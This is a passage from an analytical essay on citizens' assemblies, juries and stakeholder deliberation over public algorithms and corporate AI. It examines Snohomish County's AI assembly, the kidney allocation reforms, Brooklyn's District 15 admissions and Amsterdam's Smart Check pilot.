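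Accounts differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League wrote that 40 residents began work on the weekend of 2 May, and *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's notice for a later event with the organisers, also gives 40. Sanford (2026), who reported on the assembly for Cascade PBS in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, gives 29.

Judging by the organisers' other figures, 29 people very probably finished, rather than 40. In the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*, they put the work at roughly 40 hours per person. They also put the whole group's total at "more than 1,000 hours", which fits 29 people (1,160 hours) better than 40 (1,600 hours). One proposal failed with 79 per cent of the vote, which matches 23 votes out of 29. If 40 people had voted, the nearest possible results would have been 77.5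 and 80 per cent. It is less clear whether 40 people started or whether that was only the planned size. If 40 did start, more than a quarter left, and the group may no longer have matched the county as well as intended.

KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of the three weekends. The group included a police officer in training, a retired engineer, a social worker and a software engineer who used AI every day. Some members wanted the county to use no AI, and others thought the county would fall behind without it.

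On the first weekend, experts in technology, law and government gave talks and took questions. Small groups then studied a list of the AI tools the county already used, including number-plate cameras and a program called Cora that helps emergency call handlers decide what to ask. Several people had not known about these tools, and one asked, with an expletive, "Why are we here if they're already using this."

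On the second weekend, participants acted out scenes, including one in which a caller reports a heart attack to an automated system that does not recognise the call as urgent. They wrote proposals, pinned them to the walls and commented on one another's with sticky notes. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others thought 5 per cent was a more sensible limit.

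On the third weekend, the members voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 did. The assembly asked the county to make sure humans always take the final decision, to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, and to disclose when staff use AI to answer emails. It also proposed legal remedies for people whose data leaks, and an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees. The report separately included proposals that had majority support but missed the threshold.

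The proposal that got 79 per cent was for the county to use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. It was one vote short of the main list, because the 80 per cent rule allowed six of the 29 members to keep a proposal off it. The result left the county free to replace departments and types of job with AI, which most of the assembly opposed.

One complaint about the process matters for anyone who wants to copy it. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, said the facilitators steered people back to the set question whenever they raised the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote recommendations on the subject in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix. The organisers replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls directly. This was reasonable, but the county does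 have some control over data centres. Later in June the council paused data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*), though nothing suggests that the assembly prompted the pause.

Several participants also asked why no county employees spoke to them. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although council member Nate Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. Independence matters, but keeping staff away deprived participants of important information. They worried that AI might replace emergency call handlers, and a call handler could have told them how often Cora's suggestions were wrong. Under Forester's approach, the people who run a system would take part from the start, and others would be free to challenge them.

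Richmond (2026) reports in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the assembly presented its report to the council on 8 July and that the council formally recognised its work. Council member Jared Mead had told Sanford that the council would probably not adopt every recommendation, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed them away. Mead and Nehring were due to speak about the assembly at the New America event in November. By early December 2026, the council did not appear to have adopted any of the recommendations.

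Any new rules would also have to go through the county's usual public meetings and hearings, as HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* pointed out before the assembly met. If attendance in Snohomish resembles attendance in Massachusetts and California, the audience for the assembly's proposals will be less balanced than the assembly itself. Council members could give the assembly's votes more weight than the number of people who speak against its proposals, but no rule requires this.

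### A cross-section of the public or the people affected

A lottery is meant to produce a group that resembles the whole population, while a mediator following Forester looks for everyone with a serious stake in the dispute. The two groups may overlap when a decision affects nearly everybody, as a county's use of AI in its emergency call centre does, but they hardly overlap when a system makes decisions about a small number of people.

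If a group makes up a share *p* of the population, the chance that a simple lottery for *n* places will select nobody from it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Allegheny County has more than a million residents, and about 2,000 homeless households qualified for supported housing in a year. If one resident in 500 belongs to such a household, a randomly selected assembly of 29 people has a 94 per cent chance of including none of them. Even a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would be missing from nearly a quarter of such assemblies. The assembly could still hear from homeless people as witnesses, but they would leave before it made its decision.

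Randomly chosen residents also can't make commitments on anyone else's behalf. In the invented case of the rent grants, thirty residents might have recommended repayment plans, but they couldn't have told the city whether landlords would accept those plans.

Assembly members can offer distance from the dispute. Al Hleileh, the head of a company called Civic Marketplace, spoke at the Snohomish assembly. He told Mehr Demokratie that the participants asked who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit, and whether the applicant would ever find out, rather than his industry's usual questions about choosing suppliers. He thought they could ask this freely because they had no budget or institutional position to defend.

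A group of people with stakes lacks this distance, and it can reach an agreement at the expense of people who are absent. In a Massachusetts town, the developer and the neighbours, who both have a real stake, might happily settle on half as many flats and more trees, but the families who would have lived in the other flats would lose. A conscientious mediator would look for someone to speak for those families, but the result would depend on the mediator's judgement about who counts as affected. A random group would probably include a few people looking for somewhere to rent.

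One way to combine the principles is to hold a second lottery among the people affected. This is easier for an algorithmic system than for a housing project, because the agency that runs the system has a list of everyone the system has scored. The agency could fill 20 of 30 places from the general population and 10 from its own applicants. The applicants would not have to rely on an organisation to choose their representatives, and under an 80 per cent rule any seven members could block a proposal. The lottery would still miss people whom the system had deterred from applying, so the organisers would need to deliver some invitations through charities, as Civic Genius did. The assembly would no longer be a fair sample of the public, but it could publish the two groups' votes separately.

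Another way is to use the two kinds of group in sequence. Stakeholders would work out several options, since they know the problem and can say what they would accept. A randomly selected assembly would then judge whether any option was unfair to people outside the talks. In the rent-grant case, it would ask whether helping more people with old debts was worth 15 extra evictions, a question the charity and the housing office had settled between themselves. This order suits a dispute between identifiable parties over a scarce resource. Using both groups would take longer than using either alone, and the stakeholders might resent strangers rejecting an agreement that had taken months to reach.

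The reverse order makes more sense when a government has not yet decided whether to use a system. Residents could first say which uses they would allow and under what general conditions, and the people who depend on each system could then settle the details. The Snohomish participants who argued over an error rate of 5 or 15 per cent wanted one limit for every tool, but a mistake that is a nuisance in a staff training recording could kill someone during an emergency call. Call handlers and people who have had to make emergency calls would be better placed to set the limit for those calls.

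## Whether deliberation changes people's views and the algorithm

A well-chosen group can discuss an algorithm for days without changing its members' opinions or the agency's plans. Gosciak and colleagues expect deliberation to do more. They describe the ways planners structure public meetings as a "transformational tool" for mediating conflict. A few small studies provide some evidence on whether discussion changes participants' views. Evidence on whether it changes the algorithm comes from longer histories, including those of a kidney-sharing rule, a school lottery and a welfare-fraud model.

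### Accuracy or an explanation

In February 2019, two groups of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate, a question engineers often settle alone. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned these "citizens' juries" with a patient-safety research centre. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe them in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the population of England and the spread of opinion about automation in a national survey. They paid each juror £500.

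The jurors questioned expert witnesses, one of whom argued for accuracy and another for explanations. They then compared three imaginary systems in four settings, discussed them in small groups and voted anonymously.

| Use of the system | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
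| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors gave sensible reasons for treating the cases differently. A group in Coventry said of kidney matching, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". A rejected job applicant, however, could use an explanation to do better next time or to show that the system was biased.

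These votes show that people without technical training can make careful distinctions, but they don't show that discussion changed anyone's mind. The organisers asked about automation beforehand to choose the jurors, and van der Veer and colleagues don't report that the jurors were asked again afterwards. The jurors might also have reached similar conclusions alone. In the survey study *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, people read short definitions and marked their preferred balance on a slider, with no discussion. They too put accuracy first when they had to choose.

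The two juries also disagreed about job applicants, although they saw the same materials and heard the same presentations. The Coventry jury gave system B 14 of its 18 votes, while the Manchester jury split evenly among the three systems. A jury's recommendation can evidently depend on which 18 people serve on it or how their conversation goes.

How the organisers set up the choice probably mattered too. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) acknowledges that some experts consider the trade-off artificial, because accurate systems can often be explained. It also concedes that the questions may have led jurors to think like the majority, for whom the system gets the answer right. If system C diagnosed 1,000 patients, it would misdiagnose about 50 and could not explain why to any of them. A juror who imagined being one of the 50 might have voted differently. The witnesses also differed between cases.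 In the health cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from people who would use the system, such as recruiters, but not from anyone it might reject.

The juries had some influence on policy. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, used the results in official guidance, where they advise organisations to consider the context when explaining AI decisions. Industry representatives had made the same point at separate round tables, so the juries were not the only influence. The guidance is also general advice, which is much easier to change than a system that a hospital has already bought.

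### A model as something to argue about

Min Kyung Lee, who led the food-rescue study in Pittsburgh, later worked with Zhang, Walker and colleagues on *Deliberating with AI* (2023), which used an algorithm to start a discussion rather than make decisions. They built a web tool that lets people train a simple model on an organisation's past decisions, and tried it with nine students and seven staff at an American university, using the records of 2,207 applicants to a master's programme.

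Each participant first looked at the data and chose which of 18 features, such as grades, test scores and work experience, a model should use. The group then discussed these choices and agreed on a shared model, by majority vote where necessary. Finally, participants compared the models' predictions with the university's real decisions, including those about individual applicants. Each of the four sessions lasted up to two and a half hours.

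Participants learned something about the university from the models. One staff member saw how heavily past committees had relied on a standardised test, the GRE. Another noticed that some admitted students had high marks in its quantitative section and lower scores elsewhere, and concluded that "we overvalued the GRE Quant". At least one student also reconsidered her view after hearing someone else suggest adjustable weights, and agreed that a model without them might penalise people who had taken harder courses.

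The sessions also revealed a disagreement worth discussing. Nearly all the students preferred a model that admitted some people whom past committees had rejected, since it gave more applicants a chance. Some staff worried more about admitting someone who would fail. Zhang and colleagues held separate sessions because a student might later take a course taught by someone in the room, so the two groups never discussed this together. Separating them probably made the students more candid, but it prevented the exchange that Forester would consider most useful. Even among themselves, the staff tended to avoid discussing gender and ethnicity, though a few said more in private interviews.

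Participants often moved away from the question of which model was best. Most struggled with the mathematical definitions of fairness on the screen and found it easier to talk about which disadvantages an application should reveal. One staff member called prediction "exactly the wrong approach" and wanted software that would summarise applications for overworked reviewers. A student proposed using the model as a "bias checker" to challenge reviewers' habits. Others wanted more outreach to Hispanic applicants and more money for those who couldn't afford the fees. All the participants opposed fully automated admissions.

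This is good evidence that people can learn from a model and use it to rethink a problem, but weaker evidence of lasting changes in their views, because the findings come mainly from what 16 volunteers said during and just after the sessions. The study also could not measure any effect on admissions. The programme had already stopped using the GRE, so the discovery about test scores could not change that policy.

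### A question the Brussels jury could not ask

A more recent jury shows how organisers can limit what participants are able to change. Researchers in Brussels asked residents how an imaginary AI system should share out electricity during a shortage, as part of a project studying how such a system might work. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), who helped organise the jury, describe it unusually frankly in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*.

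The organisers chose 20 people from about 100 volunteers for three eight-hour sessions. Fourteen came to the first, twelve to the second and nine to the last. Participants wrote stories about the future, illustrated them with an image generator and debated which households should keep their power. At the end they produced seven principles, including meeting everyone's primary needs, limiting data collection and letting people object to decisions.

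The researchers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether the city should use AI for this at all, because the project was funded and set up on the assumption that it would. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Jurors also asked what data the system would use and how it would decide, but nobody could tell them, because no design existed. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the resulting list resembled the abstract principles that experts write without involving the public.

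The Brussels jury was consulted so early that it had little to examine, although consulting people early is usually good advice. It might have done better with two or three rough designs, a sample of households and the option of rejecting every design. It could then have discussed, for example, whether a person on a home ventilator should have to register with the electricity company in advance.

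The researchers surveyed the jurors before and after the process but do not report whether their views changed. A before-and-after comparison would be difficult to interpret anyway, because more than half of those selected were missing by the end. If the most sceptical people had left, average support for AI would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

### What a test of changed minds would need

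None of these studies reports measuring participants' trust before and after discussion. Trust appears in the British juries only as one of the reasons people gave for their votes. An earlier British jury of between 25 and 29 members met in 2018 with funding from the AI company DeepMind. RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* states that the jury's four days of discussion "seemed to assuage" some of the more alarmist concerns, though this is the organisers' impression. Jurors also accepted AI more readily in the health service, which they already trusted, than in the police, which some of them did not. Trust in an institution may therefore shape people's conclusions about its algorithms, as well as the other way round.

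For a better test, researchers would ask people the same questions privately before and after the discussion, and compare them with similar people who got the same information but did not discuss it. Suppose half of each group favours the most accurate system at the start. If support rises to 80 per cent among those who talk and to 75 per cent among those who only read, the discussion accounts for about 5 points of the rise and the information for the other 25. The researchers should ask again some months later. They should also ask people outside the group whether they trust the result, because public confidence depends mostly on people who did not take part.

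A change of opinion is not necessarily an improvement. People may become less worried because they understand a system better, or because a friendly expert left out its faults. Participants might also keep their original opinions and still find a rule they can all accept, which is the kind of result Forester looks for.

### Ten years of argument about kidneys

In the United States, a computer ranks the patients on the waiting list whenever a deceased donor's kidney becomes available. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the ranking rule under federal supervision. For many years the rule relied mainly on how long patients had waited. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) recounts how doctors, patients, officials and statisticians spent about a decade replacing it.

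According to a timeline from UNOS (2013), the non-profit that ran the network, its board asked for a review in 2003 and held public hearings. The next year, the board told its committee to examine whether the rule should consider how much each patient would benefit. At one of the hearings, priority for children was the only policy everyone seemed to agree on (amednews, 2005).

The committee came to favour a measure called Life Years from Transplant (LYFT):

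LYFT = expected years of life with a transplant − expected years of life without one

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 35 more years with a new kidney and 15 on dialysis, while a 65-year-old would live 12 more years with a new kidney and 6 on dialysis. The younger patient's LYFT is 20 and the older patient's is 6, so by LYFT alone the younger patient ranks higher even if the older one has waited longer. The committee's proposal, described in a request for public comment from OPTN/UNOS (2008), combined LYFT with time on dialysis and the quality of the donated kidney in a single score.

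LYFT became the main topic of a public forum in Dallas in 2007. Its supporters could argue that kidneys are scarce and that the rule should save as many years of life as possible. Critics replied that it would push older people and those with other life-shortening illnesses down the list. They also doubted that anyone could predict an individual's survival well enough to rank patients by it. After further consultation, including a second forum in St Louis in 2009, the committee dropped LYFT.

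The committee next proposed reserving the best fifth of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest and giving most of the others to people close to the donor's age. Federal officials advised that matching by age could break the law against age discrimination, and the committee dropped age matching too.

The board approved the final rule in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. It offers the best 20 per cent of kidneys first to the 20 per cent of adults who, according to a formula, would live longest after a transplant. For most other kidneys, waiting time still matters a great deal, but it now starts when a patient begins dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. The rule also gives extra priority to "highly sensitised" patients, whose immune systems would reject most kidneys, and keeps a priority for children.

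The compromise did not satisfy everyone. In *New UNOS Standards for Kidney Allocation* (Myers, 2014), a patient recalls a surgeon drawing four boxes for donors of different ages and crossing out the box for the youngest. Older patients were still formally eligible for the best kidneys, but the rule put them behind others, and James Myers asked whether this was discrimination.

### What changed the kidney rule

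A presentation from OptumHealth Education reports that the new rule reduced disparities for highly sensitised patients. Black patients' share of transplants also rose, largely because many of them had spent years on dialysis before joining the waiting list. Older patients received fewer transplants. These results came from the rule itself, so a committee that met in private could have produced them by adopting the same rule.

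Public argument deserves more credit for the choice of rule. It showed how strongly patients objected to a pure calculation of benefit, and the final version applies expected survival to a fifth of the kidneys instead of all of them. But doubts about the accuracy of LYFT also counted against it, and the law ruled out age matching. The National Academies' *Saving More Lives and Enhancing Equity with Deceased Donor Organ Allocation Policies* explains that federal regulation also requires allocation policies to make the best use of donated organs and take medical urgency into account. A forum therefore could not simply have voted for a lottery.

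The participants reached agreement partly by leaving out a hard problem. Where patients lived strongly affected their chances of a transplant, and the network decided not to address this in the new rule. It later replaced the old local boundaries with a circle around each donor's hospital. HHS (2021), a letter from the federal health department, reports that eight organisations that collect organs asked for a delay, four transplant centres supported the change, and the department put it on hold while it considered the complaints. The circles took effect in March 2021.

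A decade of open debate also left a serious error in one of the rule's inputs. Laboratories commonly used a formula that adjusted a test of kidney function for race, which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier and could set them back in the queue. In 2022 the network banned the use of this formula in deciding patients' places in the queue, and it then required hospitals to correct the waiting times of those affected.

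As of December 2026, the main priorities from 2014 still appear to be in force. The network has been working on a replacement that would combine all the factors in one score. To help set the weights, it asked members of the public to compare pairs of factors, much as Lee and colleagues asked people to compare food pantries. The long argument settled the rule for a time, but each later revision has needed further debate.

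### How District 15 dropped selective admissions

Brooklyn's District 15 includes wealthy neighbourhoods such as Park Slope and poorer ones such as Sunset Park and Red Hook. Families could apply to any of its middle schools, but many chose pupils by "screens" such as grades, test scores, attendance and auditions. By 2018, 81 per cent of white pupils attended three of the eleven schools and 64 per cent of Latino pupils attended three, according to The Chief Leader.

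Parents, school leaders and local politicians had campaigned on the issue for years. The city's education department agreed to a public process in 2017 after what Chalkbeat's *New York City inches towards a diversity plan for middle schools* (2017) called sustained pressure. At least one well-connected community organiser declined to take part.

The department hired WXY Studio, an urban planning firm, to run the process and left the recommendations to a Working Group, which had 16 members according to the City of New York. They included parents, students, teachers, head teachers, campaigners and officials. WXY Studio's *D15 Diversity Plan* (2018) describes four large public events and more than 80 smaller meetings, some in Spanish or Mandarin. The organisers tried to provide food, childcare, transport and translation.

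Even so, people from the richer and whiter neighbourhoods dominated the public events and the survey. The organisers responded by holding meetings for groups that had stayed away and giving more weight to underrepresented areas in the survey results. Many people across the district saw screens as a fair reward for hard work and worried about abolishing all of them, but these steps showed that respondents in Sunset Park clearly opposed them. People at the smaller meetings also raised problems that a ranking of schools could not show, such as harassment of Black pupils on the way to some schools and Latino parents feeling unwelcome on some tours.

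The Working Group recommended ending every screen. Families would still rank the schools, but each school would offer 52 per cent of its places first to children who came from low-income families, were learning English or lived in temporary housing. The 52 per cent matched the low-income share of the district's pupils at the time. The reform changed the priorities used by the computer that matched children to schools, but the computer could otherwise work much as before. The group considered this a measured approach and left stricter limits on choice for later. If schools were still too far from the district average after four years, a new round of community planning would follow.

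The department accepted 60 of the group's 64 recommendations, including these, and the new system began in autumn 2019. In the first year, eight of the eleven schools met the target for their mix of pupils, up from three. K-12 Dive reported that white, affluent families had not left, as some had feared they would.

WXY Studio's *District 15 Diversity Plan Evaluation & Reflection* (2024) followed the results for longer:

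| Measure | 2018–19, before the plan | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank for economic segregation of middle schools, out of 32 districts (1 = most segregated) | 2nd | 19th |
| Priority pupils who got their first choice | 52% | 83% |
| Other pupils who got their first choice | 45% | 46% |
| Other applicants who listed 11 or 12 schools | 5% | 61% |

Two schools in Sunset Park remained isolated, with high proportions of priority pupils. Middle school enrolment fell by 11 per cent in the district after 2018 but by 14 per cent across the city, so families do not seem to have left because of the plan. Test scores suggest that priority pupils did not suffer academically. Before the plan, they scored 4 per cent higher in maths than similar pupils elsewhere in the city, and in 2022–23 they scored 7 per cent higher.

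### What the District 15 meetings contributed

WXY Studio was evaluating a process it had run, though it used the education department's data for the figures above. A comparison with District 15's elementary schools strengthens its case. They serve the same neighbourhoods but were not part of the plan, and they remain the most economically segregated in the city. The new admissions rule therefore very probably caused much of the change in the middle schools.

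The effect of the meetings is harder to establish. The department could have ordered the same lottery without them, and years of campaigning had already put integration on its agenda. The Working Group also included members of organisations that campaigned for fairer admissions, some of whom may have wanted to end the screens from the start. Nobody recorded the members' views beforehand, so the recommendation doesn't show whether discussion changed those views. The longer lists of schools on people's applications don't show a change of views either. When a school replaces selection by grades with a lottery, applicants have reason to list more schools even if their opinion of those schools is the same.

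The meetings more plausibly shaped the details of the plan and made it easier to adopt. People in every neighbourhood supported some priority for poorer children, and most wanted to keep the right to choose. The final rule provided both. The meetings also produced recommendations about translation, discipline and teaching that a technical review of admissions would probably have missed. In WNYC's *Sweeping School Desegregation Plan Approved in Brooklyn*, the schools chancellor, Richard Carranza, described the method as "top-down, bottom-up" because the city paid for the work and communities did it. That description is fair if "top-down" includes the final decision.

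WXY Studio's *D15 Diversity Plan*, a page on the firm's website, also credits the process with greater trust between families and the department, but gives no measurement. The 2024 evaluation found that awareness of the plan varied across communities, even among families who had priority. Families who have never heard of the process can benefit from the new rule, but the meetings give them little reason to trust the department more.

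### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam consulted the people affected by Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for closer checks on errors and fraud, and went ahead with it against their advice. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the model in 2025.

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city's developers chose a model that people could inspect, left out nationality and gender, and tested the results for bias. They found that an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens, and they reduced the difference by changing the weights of the training examples.

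The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Members objected to the project. They questioned whether the city should use such a system on people asking for help, a more basic concern than which fairness measure to choose. The developers could adjust the model to address unequal error rates, but not to resolve this objection.

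The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023. The bias returned in a different form, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to help. The city ended the project later that year.

The council got the outcome it wanted but did not bring it about. If the pilot had met the city's targets, Smart Check would probably have gone into regular use. The objections may have made officials more willing to stop once the results were poor, but the memory of the childcare scandal could just as easily have done so. The city also deserves some credit for testing the model before adopting it and acting on the result.

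Earlier and more open discussion might have changed the question. Some mistakes on a welfare form are honest, so caseworkers and applicants might have looked at why people make them and tried a simpler form or help filling it in. A fraud model can only sort the applications that arrive. Doing nothing would have had a drawback too, because caseworkers also investigate people who have done nothing wrong.

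### Who could say no

| | Kidney rule | District 15 | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who made the decision** | The network's board, under federal supervision | The education department, which accepted most of the Working Group's plan | The city government |
| **When the public was heard** | Before the committee had chosen a formula | Before anyone had designed the new admissions rule | After the city had begun developing a model |
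| **Could objectors stop it?** | They helped to defeat one formula, but kidneys still needed some rule | They could end the screens, but children still needed places | The city could have stopped at any time, but the council could not make it |
| **Main limits on discussion** | Federal law, medical evidence and the shortage of kidneys | The department's approval and segregated neighbourhoods | The city's commitment to trying the model |

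In all three cases an official body kept the final decision, so formal control alone does not explain the different results. The education department had agreed to let others write the first draft of the District 15 plan. Rejecting that draft after a year of public meetings would have been embarrassing, which gave the Working Group influence beyond its formal powers. Amsterdam's council could only comment on a plan that officials had written, and the officials risked much less embarrassment by ignoring its comments.

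Timing probably helped for a similar reason. The kidney committee could give up LYFT without switching off a working system, and District 15 had no new lottery to defend when the meetings began. By contrast, Amsterdam had already invested in a model, and in San Francisco the Board chose a direction before the promised meetings with families. People need to be involved early enough to change the plan, but they also need a real decision to influence. The Brussels jury had none, and it had less effect than either successful group even though it met earlier.

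Whether people can realistically reject an algorithm altogether depends on the case. Someone has to decide who gets a kidney or a school place, so rejecting one algorithm means using some other rule. But a city can process welfare applications without a fraud model, so refusing one is a realistic choice. Developers rarely offer that choice, partly because, as *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) found, top-down constraints from their organisations largely settle what is open to discussion. If using no algorithm is possible but participants aren't offered that option, the most important decision has already been made.

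### What three cases can prove

These cases are well known partly because something interesting happened. Robinson wrote about kidney allocation because the process was unusually open, and journalists investigated Amsterdam because a careful project had failed. Hundreds of other agencies may have held meetings that changed nothing and attracted no attention. The cases therefore can't show how often deliberation changes an algorithm, or whether the changes are usually improvements.

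These cases can disprove some sweeping claims. Participation can change a system, since District 15 dropped selective admissions on the recommendation of its Working Group. Amsterdam shows that consulting people does not guarantee them influence, even when officials are careful and well-meaning. Long deliberation can also fail to expose bias, since people argued about kidney allocation for ten years and still missed a biased formula.

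A stronger claim would need cases that researchers choose before they know the results. They could list every algorithm that a group of cities plans to buy in a given year, record what each city intends to do, and check two years later what it did. The comparison would be fairer if chance decided which projects included deliberation and which included only a survey. New York could have tried something like this when it approved the District 15 plan and announced $2 million to help other districts develop their own. If more districts had applied than the money could cover, a lottery among them would have created two similar groups, one with the public process and one without.

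## Whether the practice carries over to companies and products used worldwide

The bodies behind the kidney rule and District 15's admissions each served a defined population under a government that could overrule them. A company whose chatbot has users in a hundred countries answers to no single government. It may release a new version before a study group finishes its work, and the law seldom requires it to hold a hearing.

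### What the practice needs from a city

Forester's mediators rely on a shared place more than their stories make obvious. Adler could find out who cared about gathering rights in Hawaii by talking to people on both sides. Opponents in a land dispute can visit the land together, and they will meet again, so breaking a promise has consequences for them. They also know where to protest when officials ignore them, and a permit or a council vote may give them something to bargain with. The people affected by a chatbot's memory settings don't know one another, and most of them don't know that there is anything to dispute.

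Much of the rest would carry over fairly easily. A product manager can ask a worried parent what they are most afraid of losing, and can tell participants in advance what will happen to their suggestions. If a company is designing a chatbot for teenagers, then parents, teenagers, teachers and engineers can agree on what they need to find out before anyone proposes a rule. However, a company has less reason than a city council to accept an answer it dislikes.

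Frequent new versions are another difficulty, because a group might approve a chatbot in March and find in June that the group's conditions no longer fit the current version. But frequent revision also gives people more chances to correct mistakes, provided somebody keeps checking the product. The off-road riders and their opponents in California kept a permanent round table to monitor vehicle use, and a company could keep a standing group to check each release against agreed measures.

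### What companies have tried

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has run "Community Forums" since 2022, most of them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums use deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what a representative sample of people would think about an issue if they had time to learn about it. According to Meta, participants answer a survey, study briefing materials, talk online in groups of eight to ten, question a panel of experts and then answer the survey again.

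In 2023 Anthropic worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project on Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public supplied principles for training its model, Claude. In November 2025 Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal took part in a forum on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes it as the first industry-wide forum.

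| Exercise | Participants | Did they talk to one another? | Results the company has named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, harassment in virtual reality, 2022 | 6,488 in 32 countries | Yes | "Mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds |
| Meta, generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 in 4 countries | Yes | User notifications, an approach to chatbot memory, a more neutral default style |
| Anthropic, principles for Claude, 2023 | About 1,000 in the United States | No | An experimental model and one principle adopted later |
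| Meta, generative AI, 2024 | 887 in 5 countries | Yes | None |
| Six companies, AI agents, 2025 | 503 in the United States and India | Yes | None |

The forums count as deliberation among the participants, who hear reasons from people unlike themselves and may change their minds before the second survey. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) explains that participants also write and rank the questions for the expert panel, a little as Adler asked his group what information it lacked. But between the participants and the company, the forums are consultation, because Meta sets the topic, receives the survey results and decides what to do with them. In Forester's sequence, the participants convene and learn, but they do not invent options together or negotiate with anyone.

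Meta's questions also assume some of the answers. The 2024 forum asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about it and can control it. This may well be their considered view, but it also suits a company that makes money from personal data. A 2025 forum on wearable devices, with 550 people, asked the more open question of who should decide the rules for this technology.

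In *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022), Meta promised to publish the results of its forum on virtual reality, respond to them and explain any action it would take. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab later announced that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results, and that the lab would hold calls to tell past participants what had happened (*Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Organisers of public meetings often neglect reporting back to participants. The record so far is uneven. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated 17 months after the event, lists participants' views but no product changes. Meta says that some results take time to use because they concern long-term questions.

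Some of the changes Meta does name are easier to check than others. Anyone can check whether mute assist exists. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* states that the results "informed company strategy" on chatbot memory, but an outsider can't tell whether Meta would have chosen a different strategy without them.

Anthropic's exercise was preference elicitation, since participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own but cannot reply to anyone. Unlike the food-rescue study in Pittsburgh, the exercise compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on principles Anthropic's staff had written. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the public's version gave less biased answers in some areas. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights,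 to those it used to train Claude. But a small internal team, advised by outside experts and Claude, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme of 2023 chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to test ways of gathering public input. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* reports that the company described this work as a complement to government regulation rather than a substitute. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, thinks it never grew to match OpenAI's reach. In 2025 OpenAI also surveyed about 1,000 people on the document that describes how its models should behave, and revised parts of it. The survey directly affected the rules, but it was again a way of collecting opinions.

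Participants in the six-company forum were comfortable with AI agents doing low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. This finding is specific enough to act on. PayPal, for example, could require approval before every payment. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports the finding but does not describe what any company did in response. Stanford announced a larger forum for 2026 but did not appear to have published any results from it by early December.

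### Obstacles inside the companies

Early research on the AI industry helps explain why companies stop at this point. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at AI companies, between September 2022 and January 2023. They had sent 47 personal invitations, and many who accepted were already interested in participation, so their colleagues were probably less enthusiastic. Even so, most interviewees could say little about participatory projects at their own companies. When a company did consult outsiders, it usually asked experts how usable a product was.

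The interviewees said participation was expensive and nobody's job. Some had to justify it by its effect on revenue. One recalled a project in which the company told staff to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The same person doubted that public criticism made much difference, because years of bad headlines had not affected the share price.

Some of this is out of date. Groves and colleagues found that companies had no incentive to publish what they did, but Stanford now publishes the results of Meta's forums. The interviewees wanted companies to work together on participation, and six companies did so in 2025. But the central finding, that participants had no power to decide anything, still holds for every exercise in the table. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials still make the important decisions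 in private.

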